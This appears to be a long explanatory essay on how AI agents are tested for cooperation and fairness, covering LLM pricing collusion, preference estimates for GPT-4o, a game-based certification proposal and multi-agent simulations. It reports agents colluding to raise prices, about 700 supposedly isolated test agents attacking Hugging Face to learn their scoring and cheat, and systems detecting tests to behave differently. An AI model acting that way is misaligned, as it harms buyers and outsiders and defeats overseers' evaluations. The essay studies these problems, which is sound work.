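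The cause of the agents' high prices affects whether "cooperation" is the right word for their behavior. Economists have had a similar dispute about simpler learning programs, whose high prices may come from coordination or from too little experimenting with low ones, though buyers pay the same in either case.

### Replications and disputes

The effect also appears in models other than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, about 22 percent above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price, so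 the finding that both prompts raise prices did not hold for this model.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that collusion depends on how similar the sellers are. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each one planned, what data it saw and how many sellers competed:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
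| Two that aim for long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run and one short-run | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three that aim for long-run profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has less to lose from retaliation, and a seller who can't see its competitor's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. These explanations fit the results for unequal sellers. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Their prompt still asked for profits over many periods, which may explain the small effect.

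Mixing different models in a market doesn't always reduce collusion, either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 percent, a DeepSeek model 24 percent and GPT-5 nano none. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, while those that included Claude were less collusive.

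GPT-5 nano's result shows how a score based on sellers' profits can mislead. Its sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the sellers earned no extra profit. By that score, they looked no more collusive than competitive sellers, although buyers paid more than they would have under full collusion.

In the mixed markets, Gemini started with the highest prices and kept them highest, which allowed the other sellers to charge more too. DeepSeek and Claude then priced slightly below Gemini and earned more than it did, so the seller that helped the group most did not benefit most. Gemini also did the most to keep prices up for buyers, though it might look like a generous player whom the others exploited if the game counted only the sellers.

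All these agents had instructions to pursue profit, so their high prices are weak evidence of their values. The instructions also don't determine how an agent will behave. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion with other sellers, it said no. A merchant who relied on that answer could still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

### Cooperation outside markets

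Agents can also cooperate against outsiders where no one has assigned any payoffs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test scored them, so that they could cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, much as a player contributes in a public goods game. According to a passage from the report quoted on the forum LessWrong, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join. A score that counted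 only cooperation among the agents would have rated this refusal as a failure. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and says they were often unreliable, so details may be wrong.

A report of a cooperation score should therefore state who is affected and how. "The agent cooperated in 90 percent of rounds" may describe a helpful partner or a member of a cartel. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is still useful when only the two players have anything at stake, because joint cooperation is then better for everyone concerned. But a high score there doesn't show that the agent will also be good for people in games that affect outsiders.

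### Adding the people affected

A tester can repair the game by including outsiders and stating their payoffs. It isn't enough to add buyers to the price game and see whether the agent charges less, because a selfish agent would also undercut its competitor in a one-shot game. The tester needs a second version in which the sellers' payoffs stay the same but the buyers get 5 points whatever happens. High prices then raise the total from 7 to 11. Agents with different concerns would choose differently:

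| What the agent values | Buyers unaffected | High prices harm buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own points | Low price | Low price |
| Both sellers' points equally | High price | High price |
| Everyone's points equally | High price | Low price |

Only the last agent changes its choice to protect the buyers. This comparison requires a prompt that describes the buyers' payoffs and does not tell the agent to maximise its own profit.

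The tester can also vary the harm to see how much weight the agent gives to buyers. Suppose the agent values both sellers' points fully and each of the buyers' points at w. In the original example, if the other seller charges the high price, matching it is worth 6 + 2w and undercutting it is worth 5 + 4w, so the agent should undercut if w is above one half. If the other seller charges the low price, charging the high price is worth 5 + 4w and matching the low price is worth 2 + 8w, so the agent should match if w is above three quarters. The agent's choice therefore depends here too on what it expects the other seller to charge, and the tester should state that price in some of the trials.

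Experimenters have used similar designs with people. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) compares repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with and without harm to outsiders, and sets out two opposing predictions. People who care about everyone's outcome should find collusion harder to sustain, but outsiders could strengthen the bond between the players. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), joint cooperation could harm a passive third person. This reduced cooperation particularly among women who were prone to guilt.

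Another remedy is to change the sellers' own payoffs. Garra charged the agents the damages they could expect to pay for high prices, which brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt was only partly effective. Charging damages protects buyers even from agents that don't care about them, so it may be the better way to run a market, but it reveals little about whether an agent gives weight to other people. Developers can also try to change the agent itself. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) reports that one form of fine-tuning made a pricing agent resist stable collusion.

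Adding outsiders to the game can reveal harm only to the people the tester thinks to include. In a price experiment, buyers are an obvious choice, but a real pricing agent might also affect suppliers, employees or customers in another market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. A test that checked only for collusion between rival sellers would miss this harm to consumers.

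The tester also has to decide how to weigh sellers' gains against buyers' losses. Adding up the points treats a point for a seller as equal to a point for a buyer, which may be reasonable for concert tickets but not for a medicine that some buyers can't do without. Publishing each group's payoff next to the total lets readers apply their own weights.

A payoff table also lists the available actions in advance, but an agent with access to real systems may find others. Hugging Face had no part in the task OpenAI set its agents, so a table of those affected by the task would probably have left it out.

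## Estimating fairness from games and certifying AI systems by it

Varying the harm to buyers shows roughly how much weight a seller gives them. In the same way, economists use people's choices to estimate how strongly they dislike unequal outcomes, and some researchers now do this for language models. Three of them propose certifying AI systems on the results, so it matters whether the estimates help predict behavior outside the games.

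### Fairness or fear of rejection

The estimates come mostly from games about dividing money. In an ultimatum game over 10 points, a proposer may offer 5 because an equal split seems fair, or only because the responder might reject a lower offer, which would leave both with nothing. Suppose the responder is certain to accept 5 points but has only a 50 percent chance of accepting 2. The proposer then earns 5 points by offering 5, but an average of only 4 by offering 2.

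The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because the recipient can't refuse. Comparing its offers with those in the ultimatum game therefore shows how much of an ultimatum offer is due to that fear. Similarly, in the trust game, the first player may send money only to make a profit, but the second player gains nothing by returning some of it.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models on both games. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five may have favored equal splits whatever the rules, or they may have failed to account for the responder's power to refuse. Four of the ten models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and how the other four compared with people depended on the stakes.

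Some models offer the responder more than half. Fairness explains this poorly, since the proposer ends up with less than the responder. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, found that the models' reasoning behind such offers reflected the risk of rejection. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), a brief on the same research, calls this pattern the "altruistic mode", which is a fair description of the offers. But if the written reasoning is accurate, the motive was exaggerated caution, since a responder has little reason to reject even an equal split.

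### More generous than which people?

Petr Parshakov and colleagues at the Higher School of Economics in Perm gave the dictator game to ten models from the United States, China and Russia. According to the Russian news site Rambler, people usually give away 28 to 30 percent of the money, and the models gave 41 to 68 percent more than that. This works out to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the money, so the most generous models split it about equally.

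In another version, players could also take money from the recipient. The models did so 29 percent less often than people, and took less when they did. GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous models, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama behaved most like people.

A second experiment from the same group shows how much these comparisons depend on the people chosen. Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026), in *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), collected 1,000 decisions about dividing 10 dollars from five models playing male and female characters. They used an experiment from 1998 as the human benchmark:

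| Average gift out of 10 dollars | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or male characters | 0.82 | 3.57 |
| Women, or female characters | 1.60 | 4.18 |

These models gave 2.6 to 4.4 times as much as people did. Relative to people, they look far more generous than the models in the ten-model experiment, although they gave no more. Most of that difference comes from the human benchmark. The ranking of the models also changed, with Grok-4 now among the most generous and a Qwen model among the least. The two experiments may have used different versions of these models, but a buyer who knew only the brand names would get contradictory advice from them.

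In both experiments, models that gave more tended to write about fairness or equality, and those that gave less wrote about rationality. Parshakov prefers to describe the giving as behavior that looks altruistic within the experimental task, and warns against reading it as altruism in the human sense.

### Envy and guilt as numbers

Economists often summarise such choices with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players, it says that an outcome is worth

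U = own payoff − α × max(0, other's payoff − own payoff) − β × max(0, own payoff − other's payoff)

α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. Only one matters in any given outcome, because a player can't be both behind and ahead of the other player.

A dictator who keeps 8 points out of 10 and gives 2 is 6 points ahead, so the split is worth 8 − 6β to the dictator, where β is the dictator's guilt. If β is 0.2, the split is worth 6.8, more than the 5 from an equal split. If β is 0.6, it is worth only 4.4, so the dictator would rather share equally. The same split is worth 2 − 6α to the recipient. In an ultimatum game, a responder would reject it if α were above one third, since rejecting is worth 0.

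Each point that a dictator gives away lowers their payoff by 1 point and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β. If β is above one half, giving is worthwhile until the split is equal. By this formula, a dictator gives either nothing or half, except when β is exactly one half. An average gift of 28 to 30 percent would have to come from a mixture of people who keep everything and people who share, which one value of β for the whole population can't represent.

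### GPT-4o's measured preferences

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated these numbers for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, six sets of payoffs for each of three games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. GPT-4o chose for both roles and guessed what other players would do. It saw each scenario in a separate conversation and had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning.

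The researchers compared its choices with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment, and also tested the reasoning model o3-mini:

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: answers cooperation with cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: answers defection with cooperation | 6% | 2% | 0% |
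| Trust game: trusts the other player | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% |

The prompt told the models to choose whatever would maximise their points. A second player always earns less by answering cooperation with cooperation than by defecting, so GPT-4o, which returned cooperation almost every time, went against the instruction. The near-zero cooperation rates of o3-mini may show only that it followed the instruction, so they aren't good evidence of selfishness.

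To turn choices into numbers, Lu and colleagues added a third preference to envy and guilt. It is a weight, κ, on the payoff that the agent would get if the other player followed the same strategy. They call it Kantian, after the principle that people should act only on rules that everyone could follow. They then assumed that an agent chooses option x with probability

p(x) = exp(U(x)/λ) / sum of exp(U/λ) over all options

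and searched for the values that make the observed choices most likely. The number λ measures randomness. If one of two options is worth 5 points more than the other, an agent with GPT-4o's estimated λ of 1.77 picks it about 94 percent of the time. With the human value of 7.19, the figure is 67 percent.

The same three researchers later wrote the certification proposal, which cites this experiment but gives different estimates for GPT-4o:

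| | People | GPT-4o, in the paper | GPT-4o, in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

*LLMs as Machini Moralis*, a January 2026 version of the paper, has the same values as the middle column. The proposal's numbers may come from another version of the analysis. GPT-4o's guilt is more than twice the human level in both sets, but its envy is close to the human level in the proposal and less than a quarter of that level in the paper.

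GPT-4o's choices fit the paper's value better. In one ultimatum game, the responder could accept 20 points while the proposer got 80, or reject and leave both with 10. With an envy of 0.18, accepting is worth 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, less than the 10 from rejecting, so an agent with this preference should lean towards rejecting, but GPT-4o accepted 96 percent of the time.

Changing the wording of the prompt had an even larger effect than the choice of estimate. Given the human participants' instructions, GPT-4o responded to defection with cooperation 95 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent under the researchers' revised prompt. In a game with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, a player who does this gets 10 points instead of 25, while the defector gets 90. Neither envy nor guilt would lead anyone to do that. Lu and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar under both prompts,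 which is true of most choices but not of this one, which distinguishes an agent that cooperates with cooperators from one that anybody can exploit.

### Does a guilt estimate mean anything if choices ignore payoffs?

Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when they had to give up less to do so. An estimate of how an agent trades its own points against inequality seems meaningless if the agent doesn't make such trades. Lu and colleagues treat their estimates as a compact description of behavior and don't claim to have found GPT-4o's real preferences.

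However, an agent with strong guilt would also look insensitive in these games. If the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma returns cooperation, both get R. Defecting gives this player T and leaves the other with S, which is worth T − β(T − S). Cooperating is at least as good if

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

With payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, the threshold is 25/80, or about 0.31. The second player in the trust game faces the same kind of choice. The table below groups all twelve scenarios by this threshold, calculated from the payoffs that Lu and colleagues report:

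| Guilt needed to cooperate | Number of scenarios | People who cooperated | GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.56 | 3 | 20% | 88% |
| 0.31 to 0.44 | 4 | 28% | 99% |
| 0.08 to 0.25 | 5 | 42% | 99% |

Agents with guilt values of 0.61 and 0.9 are both above the threshold in every scenario, so both should cooperate in all of them. GPT-4o's steady cooperation is therefore consistent with the formula. Its cooperation dipped slightly in the three hardest scenarios, which suggests that the payoffs had some effect on its choices.

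A model with a fixed rule of returning cooperation would behave almost the same way. These scenarios can show that GPT-4o acts like an agent whose guilt is above about one half, but the second decimal place of the estimate depends on the assumed formula and on a few defections. A tester could learn more from harder cases, such as payoffs of 100, 30, 20 and 0, where the guilt threshold for cooperating is 0.7. An agent with a guilt of 0.61 would defect, because defecting is worth 39 to it and cooperating 30, while an agent with a fixed rule would still cooperate.

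Lu and colleagues also fault GPT-4o for predicting that others would cooperate much less than it did. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a generous person can reasonably believe that most people are less generous.

### Training a model to have chosen preferences

When the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt to be purely self-interested, it still answered cooperation with cooperation almost every time. They then tried fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. They generated 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, calculated what an agent with a given preference would do in each, and trained GPT-4o on the answers and the reasoning behind them.

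One version learned from a purely self-interested agent. The other learned from a Kantian agent that gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. Since the researchers knew which preferences had produced the examples, they could compare them with the estimates after training:

| | Self-interested: examples | Self-interested: estimate | Kantian: examples | Kantian: estimate |
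|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The training clearly changed the model, and the Kantian weight came out fairly close to its target. But both agents' estimated guilt was substantial, although neither set of training examples contained any. The self-interested agent's guilt is almost the same as the human value of 0.24, even though it never answered cooperation with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas people did so 31 percent of the time. Either the training taught something other than the intended preference, or the estimated guilt reflects other habits. Either would be a problem for anyone who wanted to certify an agent by this number.

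The self-interested agent also stopped acting self-interested in games it hadn't trained on. It returned money in 55 percent of trust games, although keeping it would have earned more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected 86 percent of the 20-point offers and all of the 15-point offers, though each rejection left it with only 10 points. These rejections look like strong envy, but the agent's estimated envy is slightly below zero. Without special training, o3-mini accepted all of these offers.

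### From games to safety tests, moral dilemmas and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the trained models on tasks other than games of this kind. The most striking result came from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the fine-tuned model 0.84, close to the 0.88 of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The fine-tuned model also did better on a test of social bias and refused fewer harmless requests. Its factual accuracy hardly changed.

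The paper reports these results for only one fine-tuned model, which Chen and colleagues identify in their proposal as the Kantian one. The self-interested model would have been an ideal comparison because it was trained on the same number of examples in the same format. If it had improved just as much, the training format or the written reasoning would explain the improvement, not Kantian preferences.

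Better safety scores after training also don't show that scores in games predict safety. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated much more often than o1, yet o1 was far better at resisting harmful prompts. Two models can't establish a trend, but a buyer who chose the more cooperative one for its safety would have picked the one that was worse at resisting harmful prompts.

The moral dilemmas concerned self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All the models said that the car should save the pedestrians, so this question couldn't tell them apart. They differed when asked how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy such a car:

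| Likelihood of buying a car that saves the most lives | Riding with a family member | Riding with a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | 27 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Self-interested agent | 20 | 88 |
| Kantian agent | 66 | 67 |

The Kantian agent treated both passengers alike, as an agent that follows general rules might. The self-interested agent's answers are harder to explain, because its own life was at stake in both cases, yet it reported almost no interest in a car that would protect its passengers at all costs, scoring 0 with a family member and 1 with a coworker. In the paper's figures, unmodified GPT-4o or the self-interested agent was closer to people than the Kantian agent was on most of the questions. This gives little support to Chen and colleagues' claim that the Kantian agent tracks human moral judgments more closely than the other two.

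Price setting should be the strongest test, because companies already use software for it. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents compete in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. They ran each pairing only three times per prompt, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Average price | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
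|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian agents charged the least under both prompts, which is good for buyers. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula predicts that Kantian agents will charge more than selfish ones. A Kantian seller considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. The calculation doesn't include buyers. Under the market's demand formula, two sellers who give this consideration half their weight would charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the 1.47 that selfish sellers would charge. Using the trained preferences to predict which agents would charge more would therefore have given the wrong order.

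The proposal's summary also differs from the paper. It says the self-interested agents settled at the monopoly price, but their average price in the paper is about 0.20 below it.

### The certification proposal

Chen and colleagues want to use the whole procedure to govern AI systems. They argue that most current tests examine one model answering one user, and so can't reveal how the model acts when its interests conflict with someone else's. Their proposal has six stages:

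| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Select | Choose games that match the policy concern |
| Measure | Estimate the model's preferences, beliefs and sensitivity to payoffs |
| Generate | Use a formula for the desired preferences to write training examples |
| Train | Fine-tune the model or steer it in some other way |
| Validate | Test the result on other tasks, such as safety tests and simulated markets |
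| Certify | Monitor the model in use and attach legal or financial consequences |

Different uses would need different games. An AI safety board might require a pricing agent to keep prices near competitive levels. It might require an agent that manages other people's money to pass versions of the trust game, and one that allocates public benefits to treat applicants alike whoever they are. Outside evaluators would test each model through controlled access, so firms wouldn't have to publish their code or training data.

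Publishing the targets is an advantage because citizens and courts can argue about whether a guilt value of 0.6 is too high for an agent that bargains on a client's behalf, whereas a developer's promise that its model is "fair" is hard to dispute. However, the games differ in how closely they resemble the work an agent will do. A simulated market is close to a pricing agent's job, but a trust game is only analogous to managing a pension fund honestly. This matters because, in people, games predicted conduct best when they closely resembled it.

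The measurement stage isn't ready for legal use if the same experiment can yield an envy estimate of either 0.035 or 0.18. A certificate would need to give a range for each estimate, covering several wordings and plausible formulas. It would also need to report the agent's choices, because two agents with nearly the same guilt estimate can act very differently.

If a developer generates training examples from the same formulas that the evaluator uses, the developer's aims are explicit, but a good score afterwards may show only that the developer trained for those games. The self-interested agent's behavior in the ultimatum game shows how narrow such learning can be. The validation stage therefore has to test whether what the agent learned extends beyond the games it was trained on.

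Chen and colleagues accept this, writing that a behavioral profile is useful only if it predicts behavior beyond the games used to estimate it. They cite their transfer tests as a first step. They also cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made its behavior worse in unrelated areas, and research in which training for desirable traits in one area improved behavior in many others. All of this evidence concerns what happens to a model after training, but a certifier needs to know whether models that score well in games also behave well in real work.

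Researchers could test directly whether games predict behavior by scoring a varied set of unmodified models in the games and then giving them realistic jobs, such as negotiating with a supplier, with good and bad outcomes defined beforehand. A correlation as weak as the average of 0.14 in people would need nearly 200 models to reach statistical significance, and many models share training data or methods, so they wouldn't count as independent. But a correlation that weak wouldn't justify a certificate anyway. A correlation of 0.7 would be significant with about ten models, so a fairly small study could show whether games predict behavior well enough to base certificates on them.

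### Legal incentives and limits on deployment

In the milder version of the proposal, certification would give developers legal protection. To certify a model, a developer would disclose information about the reward model (which scores answers during training), document its tests, and have the model pass the approved games. If a certified model later caused harm, a court would presume that the developer hadn't been negligent unless the injured person showed otherwise.

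This rule gives developers a reason to test, and the presumption can be overturned. But the rule's value depends on how well the games predict harm. If they predict it poorly, the rule mainly shifts the burden of proof from developers to the people their products have injured.

A stricter version would require developers of high-impact systems to buy insurance. Chen and colleagues expect insurers to demand independent certification and to keep the tests up to date. Insurers lose money when a test misses a risk, so they have a reason to drop games that don't predict claims. But they would need a record of past claims to identify those games, and new kinds of AI agents don't have one. Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can claim for, so they might never notice slightly higher prices for millions of buyers.

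Under the proposal, a certificate would also cover only a particular model version with a particular system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), set of tools, field of use and authority to make decisions. Changing any of these would end the certificate or require new tests. This is probably the best-supported part of the proposal, since a change of wording raised GPT-4o's cooperation after a defection from 2 to 95 percent. Retesting would be expensive, because developers often change prompts and tools. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring only a short test after changes with small effects, but would first have to know which changes those are.

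### Firms that train for the test

A firm could build a system that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly but behaves differently in use. Chen and colleagues propose three safeguards. Evaluators would keep the exact test secret and draw it from an enormous range of payoffs, descriptions and settings. They would also look for "fair" play that ignores the payoffs, which would suggest that the system is following a superficial rule. The law would treat deliberate test detection as it treats devices that make a car run cleanly only during an emissions test.

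Keeping the payoffs secret would prevent a system from passing with memorised answers. It would be less effective against a system that has learned the desired formula, which can calculate the approved answer for any payoffs. The proposal's own training method teaches this formula with 400 examples. Such a system would also pass the second check, because it would respond to payoffs in the right way. An honest agent with strong guilt might fail that check, because it would cooperate in nearly every ordinary scenario.

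Investigators can expose a car rigged to pass laboratory tests by measuring its emissions on the road. A better safeguard for AI agents would be a similar check, comparing an agent's choices in the games with records of its actual negotiations, prices or payments, or with its choices in realistic tasks that give no hint of a test. A large gap wouldn't prove that the firm had cheated, since an honest firm's agent may also act differently outside a game, but it would give the regulator grounds to withdraw the certificate either way.

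## Testing separate properties of agents instead of whole games

A certificate based on games is only useful if the games predict behavior elsewhere. Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI agents, doubts that games with current language models can do this. In *Agent properties for safe interactions*, a LessWrong post from 25 November 2025, she argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to help. She would prefer that testers find out which properties of agents, such as keeping promises or predicting a partner's moves, lead to good outcomes, and then measure those properties.

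She gives the familiar reasons that models respond to framing, remember famous games and may recognise tests, and adds two about ability. First, results from simple games are easy to interpret but hard to generalise from, while complex games are closer to real life but their results depend on general reasoning ability as well as cooperativeness. Second, an agent may be so bad at pursuing its goals that it cooperates by accident, which could falsely reassure people.

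### What richer simulations measure

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. A full run lasts 12 months.

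If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, it will hold 2(h − x) tons next month. The stock does not shrink as long as x is at most half of h. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each tries to take 12 instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month, having caught only 32 tons each in total.

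Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this scenario and in two others with the same mathematics, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for the full year in only 53 percent of runs. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight kept it going for less than two months on average.

Many of the models may have overfished because they could not work out a safe catch, rather than out of greed. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills. Skill at calculating the safe limit when everyone takes the same amount accounted for 76 percent of the differences in survival time between models. Skill at choosing a sustainable catch without a group accounted for 92 percent. A short-lived fishery is therefore poor evidence of selfishness, although these figures don't prove that the skills caused longer survival. Larger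 models tend to be better at most things, and the pattern depends heavily on the few models that lasted more than two months. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) makes the same comparison between skills and survival for eleven models, including GPT-5, in groups where a boss or king has power over the others.

The Concordia contest of 2024 used more varied situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of story: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing social dilemmas on a reality show. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams could only change the software around it. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 scenarios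 that the teams hadn't seen. In some, most of the characters were copies of the agent being tested, and in others most were different agents.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so the agents may have been fitted too closely to those. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text or strayed from its task. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

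Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of story with the skills they expected it to require. Agents did worse on stories labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination or certain other skills, and each of these labels was associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. However, every kind of story except haggling had the persuasion label, and only the pub story had the coordination label, so an agent that seems bad at coordination may only be bad at the pub story.

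A high score wouldn't show goodwill either. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent could achieve its own goals only by finding gains for others too, so a selfish but skilful agent would do well in them.

### When cooperation comes from weakness

Tilli based her worry about weak agents on research from 2024, and she expected agents to become more capable. By 2026, the leading models were much better at pursuing a stated goal, as they showed by defecting in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games.

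In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, the most advanced models were similarly good at competitive games but differed widely in how often they cooperated. Anthropic's four most advanced models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 to 6.3 percent for OpenAI's two newest small models. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. If cooperation were mainly a sign of weakness, models with similar strategic ability would not differ this much. The different rates more likely come from how each company trains its models.

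Current models can also be ruthless when competing for money. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes Claude models behaving this way in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behavior to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. This change seems to have altered the model's tendencies, and there is no sign that the model had become too weak to compete.

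The objection still applies to small models and to long tasks. Succeeding in a ten-round game requires much less planning than managing a supplier for a year. A lack of ability can also look like selfishness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agents with long memories defected even though defecting lowered their scores.

Comparing an agent's choices with and without an instruction to maximise its points also helps to detect weakness. If the agent cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma despite the instruction, as GPT-4o often did, it may not understand the game. If it cooperates only without the instruction, weakness probably doesn't explain its cooperation.

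### Twenty-seven properties

Tilli's alternative requires researchers to study how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and to measure how far an agent has that property. She expects both to be easier than interpreting whole scenarios, because testers can examine one property in many tasks and separate it from reasoning ability and the effects of wording. Some of these tasks may also be harder for agents to recognise as tests.

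Her list, which came out of a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat, contains 27 properties in five clusters:

| Cluster | Number of properties | Example | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | 5 | Positional preferences | Does the agent want to end up ahead of others? |
| Modelling itself and others | 4 | Baseline assumptions | What does it assume about agents it knows nothing about? |
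| Communication and commitments | 6 | Credibility | Can it get others to believe it, for instance by giving up options? |
| Normative intelligence and behavior | 5 | Third-party sanctioning | Does it help to enforce norms when others break them? |
| Strategic intelligence and behavior | 7 | Pareto improvements | Does it look for changes that help someone and hurt nobody? |

The models that defected in the Harmony Game to "beat" the other player probably cared more about scoring higher than that player than about their own payoff, or had picked up that preference from the prompt.

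The version on the Cooperative AI Foundation's site, like the post, distinguishes capabilities from propensities. An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so, and a test of the capability doesn't measure the propensity, or the reverse. Tilli doesn't claim that the listed properties are desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on how people use it. For example, an agent that always keeps its promises would be a good business partner, but also a reliable member of a cartel.

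### Taking one cooperative move apart

Suppose an agent promises to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then does. It may care about its partner, cooperate with anyone, expect the partner to cooperate too, or feel bound by its promise. These explanations correspond to four properties on Tilli's list, which a tester could examine separately. Tilli doesn't specify any tests, so the ones below are illustrations.

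Altruism is easiest to test outside the game. In the game, when the partner cooperates, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gets 2 fewer points and its partner gets 3 more. The tester can offer the agent the same trade with a partner that has no move to make and will never meet the agent again. Varying the two amounts would show how much weight the agent gives to someone else's points.

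That weight alone doesn't produce what most people would call cooperation. If the agent values each of its partner's points at w of its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile when w is at least two thirds, because the agent gives up 2 points and its partner gains 3. Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile when w is at least one quarter, because the agent gives up only 1 point and its partner gains 4. An agent with a w of one half would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

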